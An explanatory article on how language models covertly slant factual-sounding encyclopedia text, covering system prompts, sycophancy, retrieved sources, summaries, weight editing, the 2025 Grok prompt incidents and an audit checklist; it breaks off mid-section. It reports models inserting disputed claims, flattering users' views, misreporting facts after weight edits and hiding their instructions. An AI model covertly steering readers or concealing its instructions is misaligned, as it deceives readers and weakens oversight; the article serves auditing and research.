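# Covert Opinion Steering in Factual-Sounding Text from Language Models

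## What covert opinion steering is and how context causes it

Covert opinion steering is influence on a text's slant that is neither disclosed to the reader nor apparent from the text's tone. It matters most in reference-style text, which is written in the impersonal, factual manner of an encyclopedia, because readers do not expect it to have a point of view. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write this kind of text in bulk. In October 2025, the company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. It had over a million articles by that November, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias.

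An instruction, an opinion or a one-sided set of sources given to a model before it writes can make its article favour one view, even if every sentence is true. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a search tool that happens to return documents from only one side of a dispute may have the same effect as an instruction to take that side.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their example, simplified to four words, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15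 and "that" 0.08. If the software draws "all", "the" becomes the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.77.

A language model's context is everything it receives before it writes, including text the user doesn't see: instructions, the user's words, earlier conversation and any documents that software has retrieved. It usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation and that users rarely see. The system prompt of Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, was 1,700 words long. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI publicly commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment doesn't cover the system prompts that other companies write when they build on a model.

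Let x be the user's question, c the rest of the context, and y an article made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The probability that the model writes exactly this article is a product with one factor for each token:

P(y | c, x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

It is the probability of the first token given c and x, multiplied by the probability of the second token given c, x and the first token, and so on through the last token. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) gives the same product with c and x merged into a single prompt.

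Every factor depends on the context, and none directly measures truth or balance. Training makes true continuations likely in many places, but at many points in an article several continuations are true. For example, a sentence about a city's road charge that begins "Since the charge began" can continue with traffic or with shops, and both versions may be accurate. If a sentence before the question praises the charge, or assigns the model a persona (a described role or outlook to write from) that approves of it, the continuation about traffic can become more probable and the one about shops less probable. Context can also affect single words and causal claims, such as whether the model writes that traffic fell "after" the charge or "because of" it.

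Small shifts compound because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. If the context makes the favourable option 1.1 times as likely at each of twenty such points, an article that takes all twenty becomes 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely, even though every word in it would have looked normal without the instruction. Earlier choices also affect later ones, so a paragraph that opens with cleaner air is more likely to continue with health than with the cost of collecting the money.

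An operator can strengthen the effect by lowering the temperature, a number that software divides the model's raw scores by before turning them into probabilities. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens, so a word that the context had made three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) measured how far context can tilt an article. Three families of models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, some of them under a left-leaning, neutral or conservative persona. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning persona produced 5.6 more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" per 1,000 tokens than the conservative one. Claim precision, the share of checkable claims that evidence supports rather than refutes, differed between personas by at most 3.6 percentage points. On control topics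 such as ancient Babylon, most of the difference in vocabulary disappeared, presumably because those topics have fewer rival accounts to choose between.

### Framing

Communication researchers call this kind of slant framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Writers make a fact salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable) by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Entman held that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

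His best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. When the question described the same option, equally accurately, as 400 certain deaths, 22% chose it.

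Models produce such frames in ordinary use. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, analysed 27 systems' summaries of BBC articles. For one article, the human-written summary cited a study and reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat was sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. One system's summary described a "growing scandal" over meat products. Both can fit the same facts, but the system's summary adds a judgement and doesn't mention the study.

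### Six facts, two entries

An invented city, Harnwick, charges drivers to enter its centre. Everyone agrees on six facts about the charge. Traffic has fallen by 12%, nitrogen dioxide (a pollutant in exhaust fumes) has fallen by 8%, and buses run 6% faster. On the negative side, shop visits have fallen by 3%, poorer drivers pay a larger share of their income than richer ones, and collection takes 30% of the revenue. An encyclopedia with room for four of these facts could print either of the following entries.

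> **Entry A.** The Harnwick congestion charge is a fee for driving into the city centre. Since its introduction, traffic has fallen by 12% and nitrogen dioxide by 8%. Buses run 6% faster. Shop visits have fallen by 3%.

> **Entry B.** The Harnwick congestion charge is a fee for driving into the city centre. Poorer drivers pay a larger share of their income than richer ones, and collection takes 30% of the revenue. Since the charge began, shop visits have fallen by 3%. Traffic has fallen by 12%.

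Every claim in both entries is true, so a fact-checker would give each a claim precision of 100%. But Entry A describes a measure that works at a small cost to shops, while Entry B describes a wasteful tax on the poor that has had some effect on traffic. Neither contains a loaded word. Most of the difference comes from selection and omission. Entry A leaves out poorer drivers and the cost of collection, and Entry B leaves out air quality and buses. The rest comes from the order of the facts. Both entries include the same 12% and 3% figures, but the fall in traffic is the first result in Entry A and the last in Entry B.

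A writer could also steer readers through emphasis, by giving one fact a paragraph and another half a clause. Attribution is subtler. "Critics argue that poorer drivers pay a larger share" presents an undisputed fact as one party's opinion. Word choice can steer readers even without adjectives. "Collection takes 30% of the revenue" and "the city keeps 70% of the revenue after collection" report the same accounts but draw attention to different shares. Writing "the charge cut traffic" instead of "traffic fell" adds a causal claim, so the framing begins to include something that might be false.

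The one unwelcome fact in each entry does little to restore the balance. Entman described the same problem in news reporting, where journalists may follow the rules of objectivity and include scattered opposing facts but still leave the dominant frame unchallenged. He also warned that a frame does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own beliefs to the text.

A rough calculation connects the entries to the product formula. It treats writing an entry as drawing four of the six facts, one at a time. If every remaining fact is equally likely at each draw, the entry has two favourable and two unfavourable facts 60% of the time, three favourable and one unfavourable 20% of the time, and the reverse 20%. If a context instead makes each favourable fact three times as likely to come next as each unfavourable one, the mix in Entry A turns up about 60% of the time and the mix in Entry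 B about 3%.

These figures are only illustrative, because a real model samples tokens rather than facts, but the same reasoning applies. A steered model will sometimes write a balanced entry, and under these assumptions an unsteered model writes a lopsided one two times in five. A single text with Entry A's mix of facts is therefore only about three times as likely with the steering context as without it, which is modest evidence of steering.

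### Neutral tone and neutral content

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy prohibits such entries. It requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. It was the first policy that English Wikipedia's editors wrote, in February 2001 (Risker, 2026, *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*). In June 2026 a working group proposed a short common version for all Wikipedias, because many of the smaller ones had no written version of their own. Under the English policy, editors may not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or uncontested facts as opinions. They should prefer non-judgemental language, and they must indicate how much support each view has, so they may not give a tiny minority view the same standing as that of a large majority.

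Covering each side in proportion to the sources can mean giving the sides unequal space. If nearly all the serious studies of the Harnwick charge dealt with traffic and air, and a single newspaper report dealt with the shops, the policy would call for something closer to Entry A than to an entry with two facts from each side, even though the latter would look even-handed. So nobody can establish from an entry alone that it breaks the rule. Some editors doubt that the rule can settle much. One, ToBeFree, objected beneath Risker's article that there is no neutral point of view, and that consensus among editors often comes down to a vote, with different results on different Wikipedias. This objection is stronger when editors disagree about which sources are reliable than when an article omits a fact that all the reliable sources report prominently.

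Of these requirements, only the one about non-judgemental language is mainly about tone. The others concern content, that is, which facts and views appear, with what weight and on whose authority. A model can use an impersonal tone for almost any content.

Scores from human annotators bear this out. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of 300 questions and answers on contested topics, and annotators scored each answer for neutrality from 0 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. On lowering the American drinking age, an indignant answer scored 0. A calm one scored 2. It reported a strong movement for change and stated that most countries set the age at 18, much as a reference work might, but gave no reason for keeping the limit at 21. Another answer used more colloquial language,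 reporting that one side finds the limit "silly", and then gave the other side's reasons as well. It scored 4. (The researchers departed from Wikipedia's policy by putting moral and emotional arguments on an equal footing with scientific ones, though little in this comparison seems to depend on that.)

### Falsehood, open advocacy and the origin of the slant

One good source is enough to refute a false statement, but no source refutes Entry A, so it will pass a claim-by-claim check. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge this limit in their own audit, which measures whether evidence supports each claim, but not neutrality or omission.

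Open advocacy can be as one-sided as covert steering, but readers know it is advocacy. An opinion column on the Harnwick charge may use exactly the facts in Entry B, and its readers can discount it because they know it is opinion. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured this difference by putting 220 contested questions to six models and having LLM judges label the replies. An LLM judge is a language model used to rate or label text, usually for stance, neutrality or manipulation. Since a judge can be biased, researchers often use several, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* did with a panel of four, or compare the labels with human ones. Pastorino and Moosavi made that comparison for 320 summaries and found that a jury of three models reached an agreement of 0.62 with experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

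Pradhan and colleagues counted a reply as covert steering if it praised or criticised one stance one-sidedly without disclosing that the model had a view, or that it agreed or disagreed with the user. When asked to argue a given side, the model openly stated a view as its own in 99% of replies, compared with 8% when the user described the question as a hypothetical dilemma and asked for help thinking it through. The definition covers only the model's own views, but a slant that an operator writes into a system prompt is also covert, because readers of the article aren't told about it and so can't discount it.

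A latent bias is a slant that a model shows by default, as a result of its training, while a prompted bias comes from something in the context. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, an experiment with factually accurate summaries of a strike and a student protest. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of the summaries by default and others under liberal or conservative instructions. Even the default summaries left readers with somewhat more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's summaries did.

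Latent bias is the slant of P(y | c, x) when c is bland, and prompted bias is the change in slant when a different c replaces it. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate results of the model's computation. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Developers can also alter the activations directly while the model runs.

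In practice, latent bias is harder to separate from bias caused by instructions, because a deployed model rarely writes with an empty context. Even the "default" summaries in the experiment came from a model told to act as a historian and teacher. Shu and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler system message, and the liberal framing persisted, which makes the role an unlikely cause. They also suggest that the two biases may interact, with a conservative instruction counteracting the model's default lean. Readers can't tell from a finished article which kind of bias produced it, but the remedy depends on the kind, because deleting an instruction removes only the bias it caused and leaves the latent bias in place.

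## Listing what the model was given before it wrote

Anyone who suspects that an article is slanted can start by listing everything that could have influenced it. An opinion can enter through the system prompt, the user's own words, the documents the model read, a summarising step or the model's weights. Different people control these, and often nobody can see them all. The list also shows which tests are possible, because an auditor can only vary the inputs they know about.

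### The system prompt

Several companies may write layers of a single system prompt, such as the model's developer and the company that builds a product on it. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each company sees only its own layer, and the end user usually sees neither. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out what the prompt contains. For example, a system prompt that Microsoft suggests to business customers tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are confidential.

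As of November 2025, Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their own chatbots, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment by the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API, the service through which other companies use its models. The software developer Simon Willison also found that they left out the descriptions of the chatbot's tools. A published prompt may therefore be incomplete or belong to a different product from the one that wrote the article.

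Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where in the context a piece of information sits. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or union leaders, and then asked for 200 words about each of the groups. In some trials the system prompt identified the user, and in others the user's message did. A classifier scored the texts for negative sentiment. If sᵢⱼ is the score when the model describes group j to a member of group i, the bias for group j is the gap between the audiences that received the most and the least negative descriptions:

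Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Averaged over all the groups, this gap was larger in five of the six models when the system prompt identified the user. The increase was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, with almost no difference for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the user's message gave the same identity, the model wrote that centrists draw on both conservative and liberal ideas.

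In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models to rank four cases for a scarce resource, in 40 scenarios such as organ transplants and disaster relief. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, identifying the user in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the default than doing so in the user's message.

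Position may not explain all of this difference, because the system prompts also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the users' messages only stated the identity. The sentiment scores are also better at detecting hostile wording than a calm but selective choice of facts. Still, none of these prompts contained an opinion about centrists or transplants, so an auditor should record descriptions of the intended audience as well as explicit opinions.

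### The user's words

The person who requests an article controls the wording of the request, but readers of the published text usually can't see it. This matters because models tend to agree with opinions in the request, a tendency called sycophancy. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites experiments by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which a user's judgement, stated or implied, strongly biased the model's response towards that judgement. An editor should therefore expect "explain why the Harnwick charge failed" to produce a different article from "describe the Harnwick charge".

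Merely naming the user's group had less effect in the experiments by Neumann and colleagues. When the user's message contained the identity, the descriptions varied mainly with the group being described, not the user's group. This doesn't show that models resist users' opinions, because these users hadn't stated any. In the ranking task, the rankings shifted more when users mentioned their tastes, habits and values than when they named their group.

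Cues about a user's preferences can come from earlier conversations. Some chatbots store what they learn about a user and add it to later contexts, so the model may receive months of remembered preferences along with a neutral request. An auditor needs the whole conversation and any stored memories or personal settings, as well as the final request.

### Retrieved and supplied documents

When a model searches the web, publishers control what the documents contain, and the operator of the search tool controls which ones the model reads. The user may see a list of citations but rarely sees which documents the tool left out. The range of sources can be very narrow. In 2025, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Grok 4's reasoning traces (its written working) showed it searching for posts by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, on immigration, abortion and the Middle East. xAI said it intended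 to correct this.

Triedman and Shmatikov measured how far documents can move a model's stance. They took 107 disputed questions, with arguments for both sides, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and reworded the questions neutrally. Each model had to choose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all the questions, and another four answered the ten on which those five disagreed most.

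When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, in every trial in which it read only arguments against the law, but in just 6.7% of trials when the researchers included a single argument in favour.

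They summarised each model's behaviour on a question in an "open-mindedness" score:

OM = (100/9) × ∑ w × |p − p₀| × f

Here p₀ is the share of "pro" answers without any arguments, and p is the share with a given mix of arguments. The factor f is 1 if the model's majority answer flips and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one split and 3 for a balanced set. For example, if the share of "pro" answers falls from 0.67 to 0.14 when three of the four arguments are against, that mix adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum.

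Average scores on the full set ran from 5.19 to 7.14 out of 100, which seems low given the researchers' conclusion that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. This is partly because even a model that began entirely on one side, always followed the majority of the arguments and ignored balanced sets would score only (1 + 2)/9, or 33 out of 100. Many starting positions were also firm. In 38.6% of model-question pairs, at least 95% of the answers given without arguments were on the same side. On the ten most disputed questions, Grok 3 had the highest score, 10.58.

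A model that switches sides after reading one-sided arguments might still describe both sides when asked to write an encyclopedia article. But the experiment shows that testing a model with an empty context can mislead. Without any arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. It stopped refusing once it had arguments to read, even balanced ones. An auditor therefore needs the documents that the model read. Their order may matter too, since earlier research that Triedman and Shmatikov cite found that larger models favour later evidence.

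Tools that summarise a single document appear to be much less of a problem. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) studied 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets, made by the summary functions in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. An LLM judge rated the articles and summaries on a scale from far left to far right. Summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles had neutral summaries.

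When a neutral article received a slanted summary, the slant tended to match the outlet's politics. Of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% left-leaning ones. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none right-leaning ones. The rest of the webpage may contribute. Of 144 summary sentences that Xia and colleagues could not verify from the article, 19 drew on other material on the page, such as the title of an embedded video.

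But the researchers note that the articles themselves may differ between outlets, and errors by the judge could produce the same pattern. The judge matched human ratings of ideological bias only 80% of the time, and an article it wrongly rates as neutral is more likely to lean right if it comes from a right-leaning outlet. The figures therefore justify recording the whole page a tool read, but they don't establish that the outlet's identity influenced the summary.

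The averages also don't show that Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Its summaries included the word "neutral" in the opening line for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Even if each change makes a text more neutral, toning down one side more often changes the overall balance of what people read.

### Summaries made along the way

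Summarising can introduce a frame even when the source and the instructions are neutral, because the model has to select what to leave out. Pastorino and Moosavi estimated that the human-written one-sentence summaries of BBC articles framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science. Nearly all the more capable models framed political stories more often than the human summaries did, and many also framed health and science stories more often. Models with additional training on the human summaries framed less, so the developer's choice of training examples probably matters. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

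The estimates are also less precise than they look. The researchers used the experts' labels to correct the model jury's, counting each summary the jury labeled as framed as 0.778 and every other summary as 0.163. Every system's rate therefore had to fall between 16.3% and 77.8%, which may make the systems look more alike than they are.

A summary can lose its party slant and still gain another kind of frame. Xia and colleagues found that 11.7% of articles that expressed no fear had summaries that did, most often because condensing the text had removed hedges and context. One article first reported that a fire was under control and then said where it had started. The summaries began with the outbreak, and the judge rated them as more fearful. The order of the facts made the difference, as it did in the Harnwick entries.

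Software may condense ten documents into notes and pass only the notes to the model that writes the article. This step is easy to miss in an audit. The operator controls it, and neither the user nor the reader is likely to see the notes. An auditor should ask for them along with the original documents.

### Changes to the weights

A change to the weights affects every later article, whatever the context. The developer controls the weights of a closed model, but anyone with the right equipment can download an open-weight model, alter its weights, and offer the altered version as a service. Users of that service would see no trace of the change in any prompt.

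Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, tested whether editing weights could make two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, misreport the positions of 261 US public figures on political issues. An answer scored 0 if it did not state the false position, 1 if it stated it without consistent evidence and 2 if it also gave consistent evidence. The most effective standard editing methods scored between about 1.0 and 1.3. One edited model said that Kamala Harris supported an absolute right to own guns, then described her work on a bill to ban assault weapons.

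These edits often failed under questioning. With one method, the edited Llama model chose the false position 95% of the time when asked a plain multiple-choice question, but only 33% of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first. Edited models also tended to return to the true position when a user insisted on it, although sycophancy may explain some of that.

A refined method, which made the evidence match the false position, scored between 1.6 and 1.9. It barely changed the models' results on general reasoning tests, so ordinary benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal it. But much of the evidence was fabricated, and checking the cited sources would expose the fabrication. The edited models also misreported the same people's positions on other issues.

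Checking sources would not expose a slant that does not rely on false evidence, such as a latent bias from ordinary training, so an auditor should record the exact model and version, who runs it and whether anyone has trained it further. The list should also include settings that influence the text without changing the context or the weights, such as those for software that adjusts token probabilities while the model writes.

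### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed these claims. When *Fortune* asked Grok for an explanation, its response attributed the claims to an instruction from xAI (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*).

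xAI confirmed that the prompt was the cause. In a statement that the technology news site VentureBeat reproduced, the company reported that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or release the wording, but it promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks on changes and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It then opened a public repository of prompts.

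Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that in early July xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI removed the line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

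Anyone could have read that line in the repository. But in its later apology, xAI blamed other instructions, which had been active for 16 hours. The local news site KEYT quoted these instructions, one of which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Publishing prompts helps outsiders, but it does not prove which prompt was running when a model wrote a particular text.

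Another of the blamed instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the update had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If so, the system prompt and the users' words acted together, and an auditor examining only one of them might have underestimated the problem.

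Users noticed the May change because the claim appeared repeatedly and publicly in replies about unrelated subjects such as business software. CNBC (2025) reproduced the replies from several accounts. A subtler change would apply only to relevant questions and would alter the selection of facts or sources instead of adding a claim. In a similar case in February 2025, a change to Grok's prompt suppressed sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Someone reading a single answer would have seen less criticism but nothing that looked unusual.

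Such an instruction can even look like good editorial practice. Suppose the city of Harnwick publishes figures on traffic and air quality, while a shopkeepers' association counts visits to shops. An instruction to use only official statistics would keep the association's counts out of the article. An auditor would have to compare the article with one written without the instruction, or with an independent list of the facts, to find the omission.

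Grok's explanations of its instructions were weak evidence in either direction. CNBC found that its account had changed by the day after the May incident. In July, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, would not show its system prompt and wrote that it had instructions not to. He later added that a display fault might explain the exchange.

### The inventory

An auditor can fill in the table below for a single article. In the last column, "seen" means the auditor has the exact text or file that was in use when the model wrote the article, "reported" means someone has described it, and "unknown" means the auditor has neither. A model's description of its own instructions counts as "reported" at best, and a published prompt counts as "seen" only if its date and product match. An editor checking Entry A might have seen the request and the source documents,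 have only the operator's description of its system prompt, and know nothing about the developer's. An unknown input should stay in the table as a possible cause of slant, because a missing record is not evidence that the input was neutral.

| Entry point | Who controls it | Who can usually see it | What to obtain | Seen, reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | Developer of the model | Developer; the public, if published | Full text, date, product it applies to | |
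| Operator's system prompt | Company that runs the product | Operator | Full text, including personas, audience descriptions and rules on sources | |
| User's request and earlier conversation | Person who requested the article | That person and the operator | Complete conversation | |
| Stored memories and personal settings | User and operator | Operator; the user, in part | Contents at the time of writing | |
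| Retrieved or supplied documents | Publishers, search operator, user | Operator; the user, in part | Full pages in the order the model read them, search queries, excluded sources | |
| Intermediate summaries | Operator | Operator | The notes passed to the writing model, with the originals | |
| Weights | Developer, or whoever trained the model further | Whoever holds the files | Exact model and version, host, any further training | |
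| Settings while the model runs | Operator or host | Operator or host | Temperature, and any adjustment of token probabilities or activations | |

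## Testing an instruction by generating the same article several ways

An auditor who has the exact text of an instruction can test its effect by asking the same model for the same article with and without it, without changing the request, source documents or settings. For example, an editor who suspects the rule about official statistics could generate the Harnwick entry both ways and see whether the shopkeepers' figures disappear when the rule is included.

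A single pair of articles is weak evidence, because two articles can differ by chance even when the instructions are identical. The auditor therefore repeats the comparison across many subjects and checks whether the differences consistently go in the same direction.

### The LLMpedia experiment

Saeed and Razniewski ran this test in LLMpedia, their machine-written encyclopedia, with three personas. They told the model to emphasise inequality and marginalised groups for the left-leaning persona, and tradition, stability and established institutions for the conservative one. For the "scientific-neutral" persona, they asked for evidence-based writing without advocacy.

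Three models (GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) wrote articles under each of three personas about three topics: Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the US civil rights movement and ancient Babylon, which served as the politically neutral control. This gives 27 combinations, or cells, of about 1,000 articles each. Anyone can read the roughly 27,000 articles on the LLMpedia website.

The persona was in the system prompt at every stage. For each subject, the model proposed section headings and then wrote the article, with links to other possible subjects. It then decided which of those subjects deserved their own articles, and the process repeated. The persona could therefore affect which subjects the encyclopedia covered, how each article was organised, and how it was worded.

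The persona's effect on the headings depended on the model. When GPT-5-mini wrote about the same subject under two personas, 2% to 6% of the headings appeared in both articles. For Llama, the figure was 77% to 98%. Since the headings varied along with the prose, the experiment measures the persona's total effect. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect on the prose could give the model the same headings each time.

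### Counting words and checking claims

To measure framing, Saeed and Razniewski sampled 30 subjects for each model and topic, all of which had articles under all three personas. A program counted words from 24 lists, each representing one kind of framing, and converted the counts to rates per 1,000 tokens. One list contains words critical of colonial rule, such as "exploitation" and "dispossession", and another contains favourable ones, such as "development" and "prosperity". The method is crude, but anyone can inspect the lists and reproduce the counts.

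For each subject, the researchers subtracted one persona's rate from another's. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 30 differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance out. With 24 lists, three pairs of personas and nine combinations of model and topic, there were 648 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 32 of them would look significant by chance if the personas had no effect. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/648, or about 0.000077.

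To measure accuracy, they had an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-nano, extract up to ten claims from each article. The judge compared each claim with evidence from Wikipedia or a list of vetted websites, and labelled it supported, refuted or insufficient (meaning that the evidence didn't settle it). The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so the article could not influence what it found. If s, r and u are the numbers of claims with each label, then:

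Claim precision = s / (s + r)

True rate = s / (s + r + u)

An article with seven supported claims, none refuted and three unsettled has a claim precision of 100% but a true rate of 70%. The gap is about as large in a random sample of GPT-5-mini's general articles, where Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. For subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, the other websites supported 57.6% of the claims.

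### What the personas changed

Of the 648 comparisons, 37 passed the corrected significance threshold, and Saeed and Razniewski say these differences went in the expected directions. On civil rights, articles written with the left-leaning persona gave more space to Malcolm X and Bayard Rustin, while those written with the conservative persona gave more to Lincoln, Kennedy and Congress. Claim precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points within any cell, so the researchers conclude that a persona changes an article's content but not its accuracy.

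The gap of 5.6 critical words per 1,000 tokens between the left-leaning and conservative personas on Dutch colonisation overstates the typical effect, because it comes from only one model. Across all three models, the left-leaning persona averaged 3.5 and the conservative one 2.1, a gap of only 1.4, so the effect must have been much weaker, or even reversed, in the other two.

The researchers also tested two subjects with little political content, quantum physics and the manga and anime series *One Piece*. They found six significant effects, compared with 37 on the main topics, and concluded that personas matter mostly when a subject is contested. But the 37 include effects on Babylon, the neutral control, and the additional tests covered only two of the models. The average per combination of model and topic was about 4.1 effects for the main topics and 1.5 for the additional ones.

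| Topic | Models tested | Significant effects listed | Largest gap (hits per 1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch colonisation | 3 | 8 | 5.6 |
| US civil rights | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Ancient Babylon | 3 | 6 | 6.0 |
| *One Piece* | 2 | 5 | 10.3 |
| Quantum physics | 2 | 1 | 3.9 |

(The first three rows add up to 21, not 37, because the researchers' list leaves out gaps below one hit and word lists unrelated to the topic.)

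An uncontroversial subject can still make a poor control. Only quantum physics was nearly unaffected. On Babylon, political vocabulary did not differ significantly, but the left-leaning persona used more words about myth and religion than the neutral one, and the conservative persona used more words about kings and conquest. The researchers attribute the *One Piece* result to broader word lists and to the story's theme of freedom against tyranny, which gives both political personas something to stress.

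### Three versions of "Malay people"

GPT-5-mini's articles on the Malay people, from the runs on Dutch colonisation, illustrate both the use and the limits of these counts. Saeed and Razniewski counted 13 words from the left-leaning lexicon in the left-leaning version and 2 in the neutral one. But the counted words include "kinship", "customary law" and "rulers", which are hardly partisan, and customary law comes up in all three versions.

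The texts themselves are better evidence. The table compares the left-leaning version of LLMpedia's *Malay people* with the neutral version and the conservative version.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading on the economy | "Economic exploitation and labor under colonial rule" | "Role in the Dutch Colonial Economy and Labor Systems" | "Economic Roles under Dutch Rule: Trade, Labor, and Agriculture" |
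| Effects on Malays | Peasants faced loss of land and forced levies | Peasants took part through tenancy, cash crops and labour recruitment, sometimes under coercion | Merchants lost income to European control of shipping and finance |
| Origins in Taiwan and the early state of Srivijaya | Not mentioned | Opening section | Opening section |
| Aceh War against the Dutch | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned, with dates |
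| Cultivation System (compulsory export crops) | Transformed land use in parts of Sumatra and Borneo | Not mentioned | Introduced elsewhere; many Malay regions had concessions and monopolies instead |

The left-leaning version also has a section on inequality and dispossession that extends to present-day disputes over palm oil. The conservative version describes a monopoly that constrained the sultanates, and it doesn't defend Dutch rule. According to Saeed and Razniewski, all three versions state the same facts, including the sultanates of Malacca and Aceh, but the neutral article on the website never mentions Aceh. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a neutral instruction produces a complete account.

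Llama's versions differ much less. Its left-leaning and conservative articles open with the same sentence. The left-leaning introduction then focuses on the Malays' role in trade during Dutch colonisation, and the conservative one on their role during the Srivijaya and Majapahit empires.

### Does a persona leave accuracy unchanged?

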